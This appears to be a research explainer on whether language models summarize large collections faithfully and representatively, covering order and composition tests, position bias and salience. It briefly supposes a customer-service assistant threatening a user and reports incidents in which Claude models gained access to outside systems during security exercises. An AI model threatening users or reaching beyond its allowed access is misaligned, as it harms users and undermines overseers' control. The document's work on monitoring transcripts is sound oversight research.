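# Do Language Models Summarize Large Collections of Text Faithfully, or Fixate on Salient Examples?

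## What a faithful summary of many texts has to get right

Companies, governments and researchers increasingly use language models to summarize collections of text that nobody will read in full, such as product reviews, survey answers, replies to a public consultation, and records of the work AI systems did. People then act on a summary of about a page. The summary may convey what is common in the collection, or it may dwell on whatever was vivid or came first or last. A reader who has only the summary cannot easily tell which it does.

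A large language model is a program that learns from vast amounts of text to predict what comes next in a passage, which lets it write, answer questions and summarize. It processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. According to Anthropic's *Glossary*, a token is about 3.5 English characters for Claude, the company's language model. The context window is the most text, measured in tokens, that a model can take in at once. Anthropic's *How large is the context window on paid Claude plans?* gives one million tokens for Claude Fable 5.2, a recent version. A product review of 350 characters is about 100 tokens, so nearly 10,000 such reviews fit into a single prompt. A one-pass summary is one that a model writes after receiving the whole collection in a single prompt.

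Many of these collections now consist of transcripts. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* defines a transcript as the complete record of one attempt at a task, including the model's outputs, reasoning and tool calls, such as running a program or searching the web. Conversations between a chatbot and a user also produce transcripts. In *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems*, Dubois, Zorer and colleagues (2026) write that reading every transcript in a large dataset is impractical.

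Much of the appeal is the low cost. The UK government's tool Consult sorted more than 50,000 responses to a review of the water sector into themes in about two hours, for £240, and experts spent 22 hours checking the results, according to the government's *Ground-breaking use of AI saves taxpayers' money and delivers greater government efficiency*. By July 2026 more departments wanted the tool than it could serve, and the government's *Consult* (2026) notice offered them a waitlist ahead of a full rollout in 2027. Facilitators of citizens' assemblies do similar work. *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025) describes how they must condense participants' views during the discussion and then write them up for policymakers. It is not clear that people are good at this either. Malon (2023) points out in *Automatically Evaluating Opinion Prevalence in Opinion Summarization*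 that nobody can hold a large set of reviews in memory, so it may be impossible to get a trustworthy human summary to compare with the model's.

### True sentences, wrong picture

Take 1,000 transcripts of a customer-service assistant. In 900 of them nothing notable happens. In 80 the assistant makes a small error, in 19 it refuses a request, and in one it threatens a user. A model might summarize them like this:

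> The assistant helped users with many kinds of billing and account questions, though it made some small errors and sometimes refused a request. When one user wanted to close an account, it threatened to pass the complaint on to the user's employer.

Every statement is true. But 23 of the 47 words concern a single transcript, and a reader could easily come away believing that the assistant threatens people now and then. Compare:

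> Of 1,000 transcripts, 900 were routine. The assistant made small errors in 80 and refused a request in 19. In one, it threatened a user who wanted to close an account.

Both summaries are faithful, meaning that the source texts support every statement. Only the second is representative, meaning that it conveys how common or rare things are in the collection. It reports the prevalence of each attribute. An attribute is a property that a text can have, such as containing an error, and its prevalence is the share of texts that have it.

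The second summary still gives 12 of its 32 words to the threat, far more than a thousandth, but it does not mislead because it includes the number. A summary is representative if readers come away with an accurate sense of the proportions. They judge those partly by how much space each topic gets, but an explicit count can override that impression.

Checks on faithfulness do not catch the problem with the first summary, and were never meant to. Malon observes that earlier evaluations of opinion summaries rated a summary as fully faithful if even one review supported it. By that standard the sentence about the threat passes on the strength of one transcript in a thousand. Malon proposes a stricter one, on which a statement should follow from many of the source texts. In its simplest form the score of a statement is

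(number of texts that imply the statement) / (number of texts)

which gives 0.001 to "the assistant threatened a user" and 0.08 to "the assistant made a small error". Two corrections keep the score honest. A statement earns nothing if it merely repeats an earlier one, and nothing if it is trivial, since every review of a shoe implies that the product is a shoe. The measure has an odd blind spot, though. No single transcript implies that 900 out of 1,000 were routine, so the most informative sentence in the second summary would score zero. Scoring statements against one text at a time can show whether a summary talks about common things, but it cannot show whether the summary gets the proportions right.

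The first summary left out a fact, and omissions are hard to find because, unlike invented claims, they leave nothing in the output to check (Karkehabadi, Hassanpour and Banchs, 2026, *COVERAGE-TRACE*). Omission is also a known problem in news. *Definitional Sensitivity in Media Bias Detection* (2026) treats an article as biased if it withholds facts that a fair-minded reader would need, even if everything in it is technically true. One of its model cases gives eight detailed paragraphs to one side and a single sentence to the critics. *What's Left Unsaid?* (2026), which studies news previews that mislead by omission, lists misleading scale or representativeness as a separate category and notes that fixing it often means stating the scope of the claim.

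Researchers have not settled on a vocabulary. *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* defines representativeness as the degree to which a summary captures one person's opinion. A better term for this is coverage, which is how much of a single source text's content appears in the summary. Researchers have formal measures of coverage, which matter most for minority views. A summary can cover every opinion in a collection without showing which ones most people hold.

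### The aggregate and two tests

DeYoung, Martinez and colleagues (2023), in *Do Multi-Document Summarization Models Synthesize?*, give the idea of representativeness a simple mathematical form. Each text i in a collection of n texts has a value z_i for the attribute of interest. The collection as a whole has an aggregate value

z = G(z_1, ..., z_n)

where G is some rule for combining the individual values, and the summary should convey z. Often G is the mean, (z_1 + ... + z_n) / n. For threats in the example, z_i is 1 for one transcript and 0 for the other 999, so z is 0.001. For reviews of a film, z_i might record whether a critic liked it, and z is then the share of critics who did. Some collections call for a weighted mean. In a review of clinical trials, a precise trial should count for more than a small and noisy one.

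Let ẑ be the proportion that a careful reader, or a second model built to measure it, would infer from the summary alone. The closer ẑ is to z, the more representative the summary is. DeYoung and colleagues derive two requirements from this definition, each of which can be tested.

If G is a mean, shuffling the texts doesn't change z, so the order test checks that ẑ, the summary's overall message, stays the same too. The phrasing and choice of examples may change. The same test works for a weighted mean if the weights depend only on the texts themselves. For example, a trial's precision doesn't depend on where it appears in the prompt. A summary fails the test when there is a position effect, meaning that an item's weight changes only because of where the item appears. Suppose a model in effect gives the first transcript a weight of 5 percent when 0.1 percent would be right. If that transcript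 contains a threat, the summary suggests that one conversation in twenty contains one, but it no longer gives that impression when the same transcript is moved to the middle.

Models can produce different text each time they run the same prompt. Anthropic notes that this happens even with the setting that controls randomness at zero. The tester therefore needs a baseline of repeated runs with the texts in one fixed order, to avoid mistaking ordinary variation for an effect of order.

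In the composition test, by contrast, the summary's message should change to match a change in the mix of texts. Replacing 400 routine transcripts with 400 that contain small errors raises the prevalence of errors from 8 percent to 48 percent, and a summary that still mentions "some small errors" has failed. In general, replacing k texts whose value is 0 with k texts whose value is 1 raises z by k/n, and ẑ should rise by the same amount. On a graph of ẑ against z, an ideal summarizer would trace a line with a slope of 1. A slope of 0.5 would mean that the summary reflects only half of any change in the collection. DeYoung and colleagues, who applied both tests to film reviews and medical trials, varied the mix by deleting texts from one side or the other.

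Passing one test is little evidence of passing the other. The summary "Users had a range of experiences" passes the order test but fails the composition test, because it fits almost any collection. Passing both tests does not guarantee a correct summary either. If a model always overstated the prevalence of errors by ten percentage points, shuffling would not reveal the problem, and ẑ would still rise and fall with z. Only a comparison with the true z would expose the mistake. The tests are still useful because the true z is hard to obtain. The order test needs no labels, and the swapping version of the composition test needs labels only for the swapped texts.

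A mean also doesn't show how much opinions differ. A film that every critic found middling can have the same average score as one that half of them loved and half hated, and DeYoung and colleagues say that a summary of mixed reviews should convey the disagreement. One remedy is to treat each verdict as a separate attribute and report its prevalence, as the second summary above does with its four kinds of transcript. The tests then apply to each of those numbers.

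### Typical and worrying

Someone who asks a model to "summarize these transcripts" may want to know what is typical of the collection or what in it should worry them. Both requests are legitimate, but they call for different summaries.

*Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) makes choosing a goal its first principle, because the goal determines the burden of proof. To find out whether a coding agent ever deletes databases, a few confirmed cases may be enough. Such events are rare enough that a person can check every flagged case, so missing one is much worse than raising a false alarm.

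In September 2026 Anthropic published an assessment of incidents in which Claude models had gained access to real outside systems during security exercises. To look for more, the company scanned about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access and had Claude review the 9.2 million that the scan flagged. The search found the four known incidents, which involved seven runs, and nothing else as severe. Those runs are about one in 69 million of the transcripts, so a summary of what is typical should omit them, but a summary of what is worrying should be mostly about them.

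When someone asks about worrying content, z changes from a mean to something closer to a maximum, the severity of the worst thing in the collection. A maximum doesn't depend on order either, so the order test still applies. The composition test needs rethinking, because adding another 1,000 routine transcripts to the example doesn't change the worst case, while removing the one threat should change the answer completely.

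So a summary that spends half its length on the threat is a poor description of the typical transcript, but it may well be useful to someone looking for worrying behavior. Both kinds of reader are misled if the summary misstates how common the threat is. A developer who learns that one transcript in 1,000 contains a threat will open that transcript and look for a cause, but one who reads that the assistant "tends to threaten users" may withdraw the product. If 100 transcripts contained threats and the summary described only an isolated case, the developer would do far too little.

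An analyst can easily slip from one request to the other without noticing. Dubois and colleagues recommend oversampling categories that are rare but critical. For example, if mental health crises make up 5 percent of conversations, an analyst should sample them at a higher rate. This is a good way to learn what crises look like. But if crises then make up half of the sample and the analyst describes the sample as though it were the whole collection, the description overstates their prevalence tenfold. Dubois and colleagues also warn that exploring transcripts is not enough to establish rigorous evidence, which requires systematic statistics across the whole set.

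### Where distortion can enter

Researchers have divided the work of summarizing a collection differently. *OOLONG* (Bertsch, Pratapa and colleagues, 2025), a set of test questions about long inputs, splits it into identifying the relevant passages, classifying them and aggregating the results. *Faithful Summarisation under Disagreement via Belief-Level Aggregation* (Aghaebe, Apekey and colleagues, 2026) separates deciding what the collective stance is from deciding how to express it. Combining and slightly refining these divisions gives five stages: reading, selecting, weighing, counting and wording.

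A summary cannot reflect a transcript that the model never receives or effectively skips in a long prompt. Such reading failures happen in practice. Anthropic's first scan for its incidents missed a set of transcripts that included the fourth incident. Selecting determines which content appears in the summary. It depends on salience, which is whatever makes a model treat content as important enough to include. A threat is plausibly more salient than a correct answer about a bill. Weighing determines how much space and emphasis the included content gets. Counting estimates, explicitly or not, how many texts share an attribute. Wording puts that estimate into language, so 80 errors in 1,000 transcripts may become "some", "occasional" or "recurring" errors.

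A model can do well at one stage and badly at the next. It might register all 80 errors and still write "rarely", or it might miscount them and clearly state the wrong figure as "about 20 percent". Aghaebe and colleagues argue that summaries of conflicting opinions go wrong because of how the model aggregates the information, not because information is missing. That would make weighing and counting the main source of error. Their argument concerns sets of reviews about a single film, and it may not apply to a collection so long that the model can't read it reliably.

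The main alternative to a one-pass summary is label-and-count, in which a model judge (a language model that scores or classifies texts) labels each transcript separately and ordinary code adds up the labels. The judge can still get a label wrong, and someone still has to choose the words for the result. But each label is stored with its transcript, so a person can check it. A one-pass summary may leave no such record, so a reader who doubts the word "some" may have no count to check.

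## How a text's place in the input affects its weight

Liu, Lin and colleagues (2023) made position effects widely known with *Lost in the Middle*. They asked models questions about a set of documents and varied the position of the document that held the answer. Accuracy was highest when that document came first or last and lowest when it was in the middle. In a simpler test, the models only had to look up an entry in a long list. Some did so perfectly, but others still did worst when the entry was in the middle.

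These are tests of reading. A model that can find any text on request might still weigh the texts unequally.

### Why the ends have an advantage

Modern language models are transformers, a type of neural network that processes text in layers. A list of numbers represents each token, and each layer updates that list by mixing in information from other tokens. A mechanism called attention sets how much information comes from each token. Most chatbots also have a causal mask, which lets each token receive information only from itself and earlier tokens.

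The mask alone gives early tokens an advantage. Take three tokens, A, B and C, and suppose that each one attends equally to everything it can see. After one layer, C is an equal mixture of all three. But B is now half A, and A is still entirely A. In the second layer C averages these mixtures, and its content becomes 61 percent A, 28 percent B and 11 percent C. *Lost in the Middle at Birth* (2026) derives the general formula. In a long input, after H layers of this kind, a token a fraction x of the way through has an influence of

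(ln(1/x))^(H−1) / (H−1)!

relative to an average of 1. With one layer, every position has the same influence. With two, a token a tenth of the way in has about 22 times the influence of one nine tenths of the way in, and further layers make the curve steeper still.

*On the Emergence of Position Bias in Transformers* (Wu et al., 2025) proved that in a transformer made only of attention layers, influence must eventually collapse onto the first token. *A Structural Theory of Position Bias in Transformers* (2026) points out that large models show no such collapse. One reason is their residual connections, which carry each token's representation forward so that a layer adds to it instead of replacing it. Because the model predicts the next word from the last token, residual connections favor the end of the input.

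Position encoding, which is how a transformer tracks word order, also favors the end of the input. Common versions tend to weaken attention as the distance between two tokens grows, and the last texts in a prompt are closest to where the model starts writing. Wu and colleagues describe a trade-off between this decay and the advantage that early tokens build up over many layers, and texts in the middle benefit least from either effect.

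Training adds to these effects. *Lost in the Middle: An Emergent Property from Information Retrieval Demands in LLMs* (2025) links the advantage of text at the end of the input to training data that often requires a model to recall something recent, and the advantage of text at the start to reading in one direction. A network that read strictly from left to right recalled the first items on a list almost perfectly, whereas T5, whose encoder reads in both directions, was about equally likely to begin its recall anywhere in the list.

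News articles usually put the main point first, as Chhabra, Askari and Mohapatra (2024) note in *Revisiting Zero-Shot Abstractive Summarization in the Era of Large Language Models*, and a model trained on many of them may learn to expect it there. Ravaut, Sun and colleagues (2023), in *On Context Utilization in Summarization with Large Language Models*, found a stronger position effect in the base versions of two Llama 2 models than in the chat versions. They suggest that models acquire the effect in pre-training, the first and largest stage of training. Favoring the opening is sensible when a model summarizes one news story, but not when it summarizes 1,000 reviews in arbitrary order.

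Training can also reduce the effect. The base model Hunyuan-A13B had trouble with facts 30 to 80 percent of the way through inputs of 16,000 to 64,000 tokens, and *Revealing the Learning Dynamics of Long-Context Continual Pre-training* (2026) shows that further training on long texts greatly reduced the problem. The architecture creates a tendency, but its strength in any particular model has to be measured by experiment.

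### Position effects in long summaries

In *On Positional Bias of Faithfulness for Long-form Summarization*, Wan, Vig and colleagues (2024) tested summaries directly on six datasets. MultiNews has groups of five news articles, and MultiXScience has groups of five scientific texts. For ArXiv and PubMed, they treated five sections of a scientific paper as separate documents. DiverseSumm has groups of ten news articles, and SummHay has sets of 100 documents that total about 88,000 words. They tested GPT-3.5, GPT-4o, two sizes of Llama 3.1 and two of Mixtral. For SummHay, they reused existing summaries by GPT-4o, Claude Opus and Gemini 1.5 Pro.

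Wan and colleagues first had to separate faithfulness from coverage. If a summary of five documents has one correct sentence about each, any one document supports only a fifth of the summary, so the summary looks 20 percent faithful to that document despite containing no errors. They therefore kept only each sentence's score against the document that supported it best. They computed the scores with MiniCheck, a fairly small model for checking whether a passage supports a sentence.

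On ArXiv, PubMed and MultiNews, faithfulness was generally lowest for the middle documents. On MultiXScience, whose inputs average only 805 words, it was mainly higher for the start. DiverseSumm showed no clear dip in the middle, which Wan and colleagues attribute partly to instructions that explicitly asked for a synthesis. On SummHay, GPT-4o and Claude did worse on the middle documents, while Gemini did better on them but had a lower average score.

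Coverage, which matters more for representativeness, followed a similar pattern and was either U-shaped across the input or highest at the start. The models tended to use the middle documents less and to make more unsupported statements about them.

But perhaps the middle documents were just harder to summarize, especially in scientific papers, where the sections have a fixed order. To find out, Wan and colleagues had GPT-4o summarize the same documents with the most important ones at the start, in the middle or at the end. They judged importance by similarity to a reference summary. The faithfulness scores, in percent, were:

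| Dataset | Original order | Most important first | Most important in the middle | Most important last |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ArXiv | 91.3 | 91.5 | 92.2 | 91.7 |
| PubMed | 91.3 | 92.6 | 93.4 | 92.2 |
| MultiNews | 92.2 | 90.0 | 89.0 | 90.6 |
| MultiXScience | 70.1 | 67.6 | 62.1 | 68.2 |
| SummHay | 73.5 | 62.7 | 66.5 | 84.6 |

For the scientific papers in the first two rows, the middle was the best place for the important sections, by a small margin. The U-shape on those datasets may therefore be partly due to what the middle sections contain. Order made more difference in the other three datasets, which are collections of separate documents. The middle was the worst place in MultiNews and MultiXScience, and in SummHay the end scored 21.9 points higher than the start.

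Wan and colleagues think SummHay differs because models concentrate on the end of very long inputs. As evidence, they had models summarize one document, then two, and so on. On PubMed and ArXiv, faithfulness fell at first and then recovered, as if the models had begun to favor the later documents. They left SummHay out of this experiment because of the cost, so the evidence for their explanation of its large gap comes from much shorter inputs.

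The order of the source documents also affected how well GPT-4o agreed with human judges about a summary's faithfulness when all the documents were in one prompt. On MultiNews, changing the order raised its accuracy from 52.2 to 60.0 percent, where guessing would give 50. Judging the summary against each document separately and keeping the highest score removes this effect, and it lowered average accuracy only slightly, from 64.1 to 63.3 percent. MiniCheck, used in the same way, also reached 63.3. With a judge this inaccurate, gaps of one or two points in the table mean little, but gaps of 8 points or more are harder to dismiss.

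Telling GPT-4o which documents to focus on helped moderately. On ArXiv and DiverseSumm, an instruction to focus on the middle documents raised faithfulness to them, but on PubMed an instruction to focus on the top documents raised it more. Hierarchical merging and incremental updating, two more complex methods, did worse than the plain prompt on every dataset. In hierarchical merging, the model summarizes each document and then merges the summaries. In incremental updating, it revises a running summary after each document, and the result often reflected mainly the first document or the last. People commonly use such methods when a collection is too large for the context window.

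### When order makes little difference

Giorgi and colleagues (2022), however, found almost no effect in *Open Domain Multi-document Summarization*. Shuffling the input documents in five datasets, or sorting them by similarity to a reference summary, did not significantly affect the quality of the summaries, except on WCEP-10, a news dataset, where both models they tested did worse after shuffling. The documents in WCEP-10 come partly sorted by relevance, and Giorgi and colleagues suggest that the models had learned in training to give the early ones more weight.

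The type of model may explain part of this result. Giorgi and colleagues used encoder-decoders, the same broad design as T5, which showed no preference for early items. The scoring method may explain more. They compared each summary with the reference summary using ROUGE, which counts shared word sequences, and BERTScore, which estimates similarity of meaning. A summary's score can stay the same even if it draws less on one document and more on another. The experiment therefore shows that order did not make summaries worse overall, but not whether it changed how much each document contributed.

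Ma (2025), in *Input Order Shapes LLM Semantic Alignment in Multi-Document Summarization*, had Gemini 2.5 Flash summarize 40 sets of three news articles about abortion, one supportive, one neutral and one opposed. The model summarized each set in all six orders, and the prompt asked for an overview that fairly represented all sides. By BERTScore, the summary was closer to an article when that article came first, whatever its stance, while scores for second and third place did not differ. Position accounted for a modest 4 to 7 percent of the variation in the scores. ROUGE and a measure of factual consistency showed no significant effect in the same summaries, so whether order appears to matter depends on the measure used.

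Rahimi, Sajjad and colleagues (2025) argue in *Not Lost After All* that poor measurement created much of the U-shape in earlier work. Many studies matched summaries to their sources by shared pairs of words, which fails when the model paraphrases. On one news dataset, 50 percent of the source sentences that this method identified were correct, compared with 78 percent for a model that processes the summary sentence and source sentence together. With the better method, five models drew on later parts of short texts more than human summarizers did, and the U-shape disappeared. On long inputs, results varied by document type. GPT-3.5 departed clearly from the human pattern on scientific papers but matched it closely on government reports.

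Rahimi and colleagues also joined two documents and swapped their order. In 13 of 15 combinations of model and dataset, the swap significantly changed how many sentences the model used from a document, and the model usually used more when the document came second. GPT-3.5, for example, used 4.03 sentences from a news article when it came first and 4.77 when it came second. They call these effects modest and emphasize that models mostly picked sentences from the same parts of each document in either order. But GPT-3.5's 18 percent increase is not trivial if the two documents deserve equal weight.

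Swapping the positions of texts in the input shows the effect of position more clearly than checking which part of the input a summary draws on. For example, *Quantifying Cognitive Bias Induction in LLM-Generated Content* (2025) counts a summary as biased if it is clearly closer to the first third of a review than to the middle third, but the summary may be closer to the first third because the reviewer put the main point there.

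Length is another reason for the conflicting results. Veseli, Chibane and colleagues (2025) note in *Positional Biases Shift as Inputs Approach Context Window Limits* that Liu and colleagues used inputs of up to about 6,000 tokens, whereas a study with inputs of about 100,000 tokens found no U-shape. Veseli and colleagues placed a relevant passage at the start, middle or end of unrelated text and varied the total length from 6 to 100 percent of the context window. In six open models, the U-shape was strongest when the input took up no more than half of the window. Beyond that, accuracy for passages at the start fell to or below the level for passages in the middle, while passages at the end kept their advantage.

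If that pattern holds generally, the same collection can produce different position effects in different models. A thousand reviews of 100 tokens each fill 78 percent of a 128,000-token window, so only text near the end would have an advantage. The same reviews fill 10 percent of a million-token window, so text near the beginning would have an advantage too. Veseli and colleagues did not test windows larger than 128,000 tokens.

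Their tasks required some reasoning, and each had a companion question that only required finding a stated fact. When a model answered the companion question correctly, position had much less influence on its reasoning. So position mostly affected whether the model found the relevant facts.

How easy a text is to find also matters. *Facts as First Class Objects* (2026) reports that Claude was no worse at finding facts in the middle of its input, even with its context window 97.5 percent full. Each query named a drug, a target and a type of test, which together identified a single fact. Reviews of the same product are much more alike, and a request to summarize them does not single out any of them.

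Sun, Delphin-Poulat and colleagues (2025), in *PoSum-Bench*, found strong position effects in summaries of short conversations and almost none in long ones. They warn that the models may have covered the long conversations poorly, which could hide a preference. The models' scores for position bias fell from about 1.5 on short conversations to 0.03 on long ones. At least part of that drop must come from the measure, because control summaries copied entirely from the first 15 percent of a conversation also fell, from 1.48 to 0.14, although they were just as one-sided in both cases.

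The most relevant null result for large collections comes from *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?*, which found no consistent trend by position in GPT-5-mini or Qwen3-30B across as many as 1,000 comments. Other recent models do show position effects. In *Mixture of Complementary Agents for Robust LLM Ensemble* (2026), a model that combined five other models' answers did better when the more accurate models' answers came last. According to the overview in *Layer-wise Positional Bias in Short-Context Language Modeling* (2026), some models favor the start and others the end, and the effect also changes with length and task. An analyst therefore can't look up how much weight a model gives each position and correct for it. It is safer to run the order test on the collection at hand, or to arrange the texts so that uneven weighting does less harm.

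### What shuffling does

Suppose a company has a year of reviews in date order, divided into five equal blocks. The model in effect gives the blocks weights of 2, 1, 1, 1 and 2. Complaints make up 10 percent of each of the first four blocks and 50 percent of the last, perhaps because of a faulty update. Then

true prevalence = (10 + 10 + 10 + 10 + 50) / 5 = 18 percent

weighted prevalence = (2×10 + 10 + 10 + 10 + 2×50) / 7 ≈ 21.4 percent

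The summary overstates complaints by 3.4 points, and will do so whenever the company runs it with the texts in date order. If the bad period had fallen in the middle of the year, the weighted figure would be 110/7, or about 15.7 percent, and the summary would understate complaints.

Now shuffle the blocks. The bad block has a two in five chance of landing at one of the ends, which gives 21.4 percent, and a three in five chance of landing in between, which gives 15.7 percent. The average over many shuffles is

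(2/5) × 21.4 + (3/5) × 15.7 ≈ 18 percent

which is correct. But no single shuffle gives 18 percent. Each is too high by 3.4 points or too low by 2.3, and someone who reads only one summary can't tell which. Shuffling has removed the bias, meaning the tendency to err in a particular direction, but it has left a random error.

Shuffling individual reviews works much better than shuffling blocks because it spreads the complaints across all positions. With 1,000 reviews and the same weights, the standard deviation of the error is about 0.4 percentage points, compared with 2.8 for shuffled blocks. With 100 reviews, it is about 1.4. Shuffling helps less with rare events. A single threat among 1,000 transcripts has a true prevalence of 0.1 percent, but its weight would be 0.14 or 0.07 percent, depending on its position.

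Repeated runs reduce the random error further. Five blocks have 120 possible orders, but five runs are enough if the analyst moves the first block to the end after each run, so that every block occupies every position once. The average of the five estimates is then exactly 18 percent. It is best to average the numbers in code rather than ask a model to combine them. Wan and colleagues had models summarize documents in every possible order and then combine the summaries. With GPT-4o, the result was less faithful than a summary from a single plain prompt.

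Shuffling the reviews discards any information carried by their order. In this example, the sudden rise in complaints may be the most important fact in the collection, and a model can't detect it in shuffled reviews unless each one includes its date. The method also assumes that a review's weight depends only on its position, so it can't correct for any extra weight a vivid complaint gets wherever it appears.

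## Whether vivid, negative or unusual items get extra weight

A vivid complaint may get extra weight because of its content, wherever it appears in the input. Suppose that a share p of the texts in a collection are vivid, and that the model in effect gives each of them w times the weight of an ordinary text. The share of vivid texts that a reader would infer from the summary is then

ẑ = wp / (wp + 1 − p)

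If 1 percent of reviews describe a charger that burst into flames and w is 10, the summary makes it seem that about 9 percent do. If w is 0.5, it makes it seem that about half a percent do. Models therefore fixate on vivid items to the extent that w is above 1.

Most of the evidence is indirect. It comes from summaries of single texts and concerns either which content a model includes or how strongly the summary expresses that content.

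### What models treat as important

*Behavioral Analysis of Information Salience in Large Language Models* (Trienes et al., 2025) tested which information models prioritize. It asked 13 models for summaries of 10, 20, 50, 100 and 200 words and examined what they dropped as the summaries got shorter. The texts were 200 clinical trial abstracts, 185 related-work sections from computational linguistics papers, 106 discussion sections from astrophysics papers and 90 meeting transcripts.

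For each kind of document, GPT-4o drew up questions that such documents usually answer, such as what treatment a trial tested. A second model answered each question from the full document and split the answer into separate claims. The score of a question is then

(claims in the full answer that the summary supports) / (claims in the full answer)

A question that a 10-word summary can answer counts as more salient than one that needs 200 words. For the clinical trial abstracts, even 10-word summaries included the focus of the study and the patients' condition, while the study design and the statistical significance of the results mostly appeared at 100 words or more. Only 26 percent of the abstracts covered adverse effects, but summaries of those abstracts regularly mentioned them. However, the models received one abstract at a time, with no information about how rare the topic was, so the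 result does not show how a model treats a rare item in a collection.

The models' priorities were stable across repeated runs. Trienes and colleagues found that the questions' salience scores correlated at 0.98 on average, though this slightly overstates the stability because a baseline that selected text at random reached 0.92. They also used a stricter test of whether repeated summaries contained the same individual claims. Agreement was still about 0.75 to 0.80, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

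These may not be the right priorities. Eighteen experts rated the importance of each question, and the models' selections had an average correlation of only 0.24 with their ratings, compared with 0.22 for random selection. For example, physicians gave a trial's statistical results the highest possible rating, but the models tended to leave them out of short summaries. The experts often disagreed with each other, especially in astrophysics, and people's ratings may not match what they would put in a summary themselves. Still, an analyst should not assume that a model shares an expert's sense of what matters.

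Asking the model to rate the questions also doesn't help much in predicting what it will select. Its ratings correlated with its actual selections at 0.33 on average and 0.56 at best.

Zhou, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *What Matters to an LLM?*, looked for these priorities inside the models. They had seven models write ten summaries of each text, from 10 to 100 words long, and scored each word by the share of the ten summaries that contained it. Names and central events scored highest, and about half of all scores were 0.1, meaning the word appeared in only one summary. The models' scores resembled one another and differed sharply from those of older methods, including one that ranks words by how often they occur in the text, while scores from summaries written by people fell in between.

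A representative summary reflects how common each point is, so it is a little worrying that models do not simply follow frequency. But Zhou and colleagues studied how often a word occurs within one news story or chat, not how many customers make the same complaint. The advantage of names may be more relevant. If it carries over to collections, a review that names a rude employee could get more weight than several that mention "the staff".

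Each layer of a transformer contains several attention heads, which distribute attention over the text differently. In a small Llama model reading chat conversations, 505 of the 512 heads scored at least 0.5 on a measure of how well their attention matched the importance scores, where 1 is a perfect match. The best head, in layer 13, averaged 0.77. These scores use attention from when the model processes the prompt, so it may begin selecting content before it writes anything. The match was much weaker for news articles.

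Zhou and colleagues also trained probes, which are small networks that predict a word's importance from the model's internal representation of it. The probes did best on middle-to-late layers, and they beat probes trained on models with random weights by 0.1 to 0.2 on the same measure. So models do represent importance internally, even though they describe it poorly when asked. These results are correlations, though, because the researchers didn't alter any heads or layers to see whether the summary changed.

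### What happens to negative and emotional content

Psychologists study how content affects retelling with transmission chains, in which one person reads a story and retells it, the next person retells that version, and so on. According to the review *Trade-offs, control conditions, and alternative designs*, these experiments show that people pass on negative information better than positive, social information better than nonsocial, and details that fit a stereotype better than details that contradict it. Acerbi and Stubbersfield tried this with a language model in 2023, and the review notes that models asked to summarize the same material show many of the same biases. *When LLMs Play the Telephone Game* (Perez, Kovač and colleagues, 2024) adds threat-related information to the list of content that survived well.

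This is the best evidence that negative and threatening items get extra weight. The stereotype result is a reason to doubt that unusual items do, because the model favored details that fit a stereotype over the more surprising ones that contradict it. Evidence that summaries give rare opinions too little coverage is another reason for doubt.

Perez and colleagues passed 20 human-written texts through chains of 50 steps, using six models and instructions to rephrase the text, take inspiration from it or continue it. Toxicity, meaning rude or disrespectful language, quickly fell to nearly zero. Positivity mostly kept its original spread when the models only had to rephrase, which is the task most like summarizing, and shifted more under the two looser instructions.

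To measure these shifts, they fitted a line to the scores at the two ends of the chains:

final score = a + s × initial score

A slope s of 1 fully preserves the differences between the original texts, while a slope of 0 gives every text the same score. For values in between, repeating the process pulls every text's score toward a/(1 − s), more strongly the further s is below 1. This slope has the same role for tone as the slope in the composition test has for proportions. The pull on toxicity was significantly stronger than the pull on positivity, difficulty or length.

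Ghafouri and Ferrara (2026), in *Lost Before Translation*, measured the kind of emotion separately from its strength. They ran chains of 100 steps with Gemini 3.0 Flash, telling the model at each step to share the important parts of a text with the next AI agent. Five posts described the same change of job with different emotions, and each went through 100 chains. At the end, a model judge still recognized anxiety as the main emotion in 96 percent of the chains that began with it, anger in 94 percent and joy in 89 percent. The figure was only 32 percent for hope and 4 percent for disgust. The angry post also became milder, with its score rising from 1.28 to 2.24 on a scale where 1 is very negative and 4 is neutral.

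Another five posts described the change of job with increasing emotional intensity. The most intense, written partly in capitals, fell from 6.75 to 3.65 on a seven-point scale. The next most intense fell from 5.05 to 1.50, which put it below a post that had started out only mildly emotional.

In a final step, the model rewrote the text for a human reader. Recognizable anxiety dropped from 96 to 27 percent and anger from 94 to 59 percent, in both cases mostly turning into hope, while joy barely changed. Most summaries are written for human readers, so this step may be more informative about them than the 100 steps before it.

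In a separate experiment, Ghafouri and Ferrara tracked 26 details from a short news story about a city's plan to renovate its libraries. The city's name survived in every chain. Percentages (including the share of residents who supported the plan), quotations and hedges had a half-life of only one to three steps. Summarizing a large collection in batches and then merging the summaries involves two or three such steps, so it could lose the figures that a representative summary needs.

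News summaries in everyday products also have a calmer tone than their sources. Xia, Batorski and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Powered Browsers Are Broadly Accurate News Summarizers That Reduce Political Bias*, collected 41,331 summaries of 13,777 political articles from 15 American outlets. The summaries came from the AI features built into Google Chrome, Microsoft Edge and Perplexity Comet. Classifiers, including GPT-5.2, labelled the tone of each article and each summary:

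| | Articles with this tone whose summaries had less of it | Articles without this tone whose summaries introduced it |
|---|---|---|
| Negativity | 34.8% | 8.8% |
| Anger | 56.1% | 2.3% |
| Fear | 21.2% | 11.7% |

The summaries toned down vivid writing the most. Of the 2,305 articles with the most engaging style, 78.0 percent got less engaging summaries. The Edge browser toned down 73 percent of angry articles, compared with 42 percent for Comet.

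Overall, the summaries were less negative, angry and fearful than the articles, but this result depends on how common each tone is in the sources. If 100 of 1,000 texts express fear, then at the rates in the table, summaries would reduce the fear in 21 of those and introduce fear into 105 of the other 900. The two effects balance when about 36 percent of the texts express fear, so the same summarizer could reduce fear overall in a collection of political news but increase it in a collection of product reviews. Labelling errors probably account for some of the changes in both directions, since the labels for fear agreed with human labels only 74 percent of the time.

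In *How Much Content Do LLMs Generate That Induces Cognitive Bias in Users?* (2025), Alessa, Lakshminarasimhan and colleagues had four models, all small or old by today's standards, summarize 1,000 Amazon reviews of electronics and 1,000 news interviews. GPT-4o-mini then classified each text and its summary as positive, neutral or negative. On average, 21.86 percent of summaries had a different tone from their source. They also flagged 5.94 percent of summaries for favoring the start of the text, but, as noted earlier, this measure doesn't account for writers often putting the main point first.

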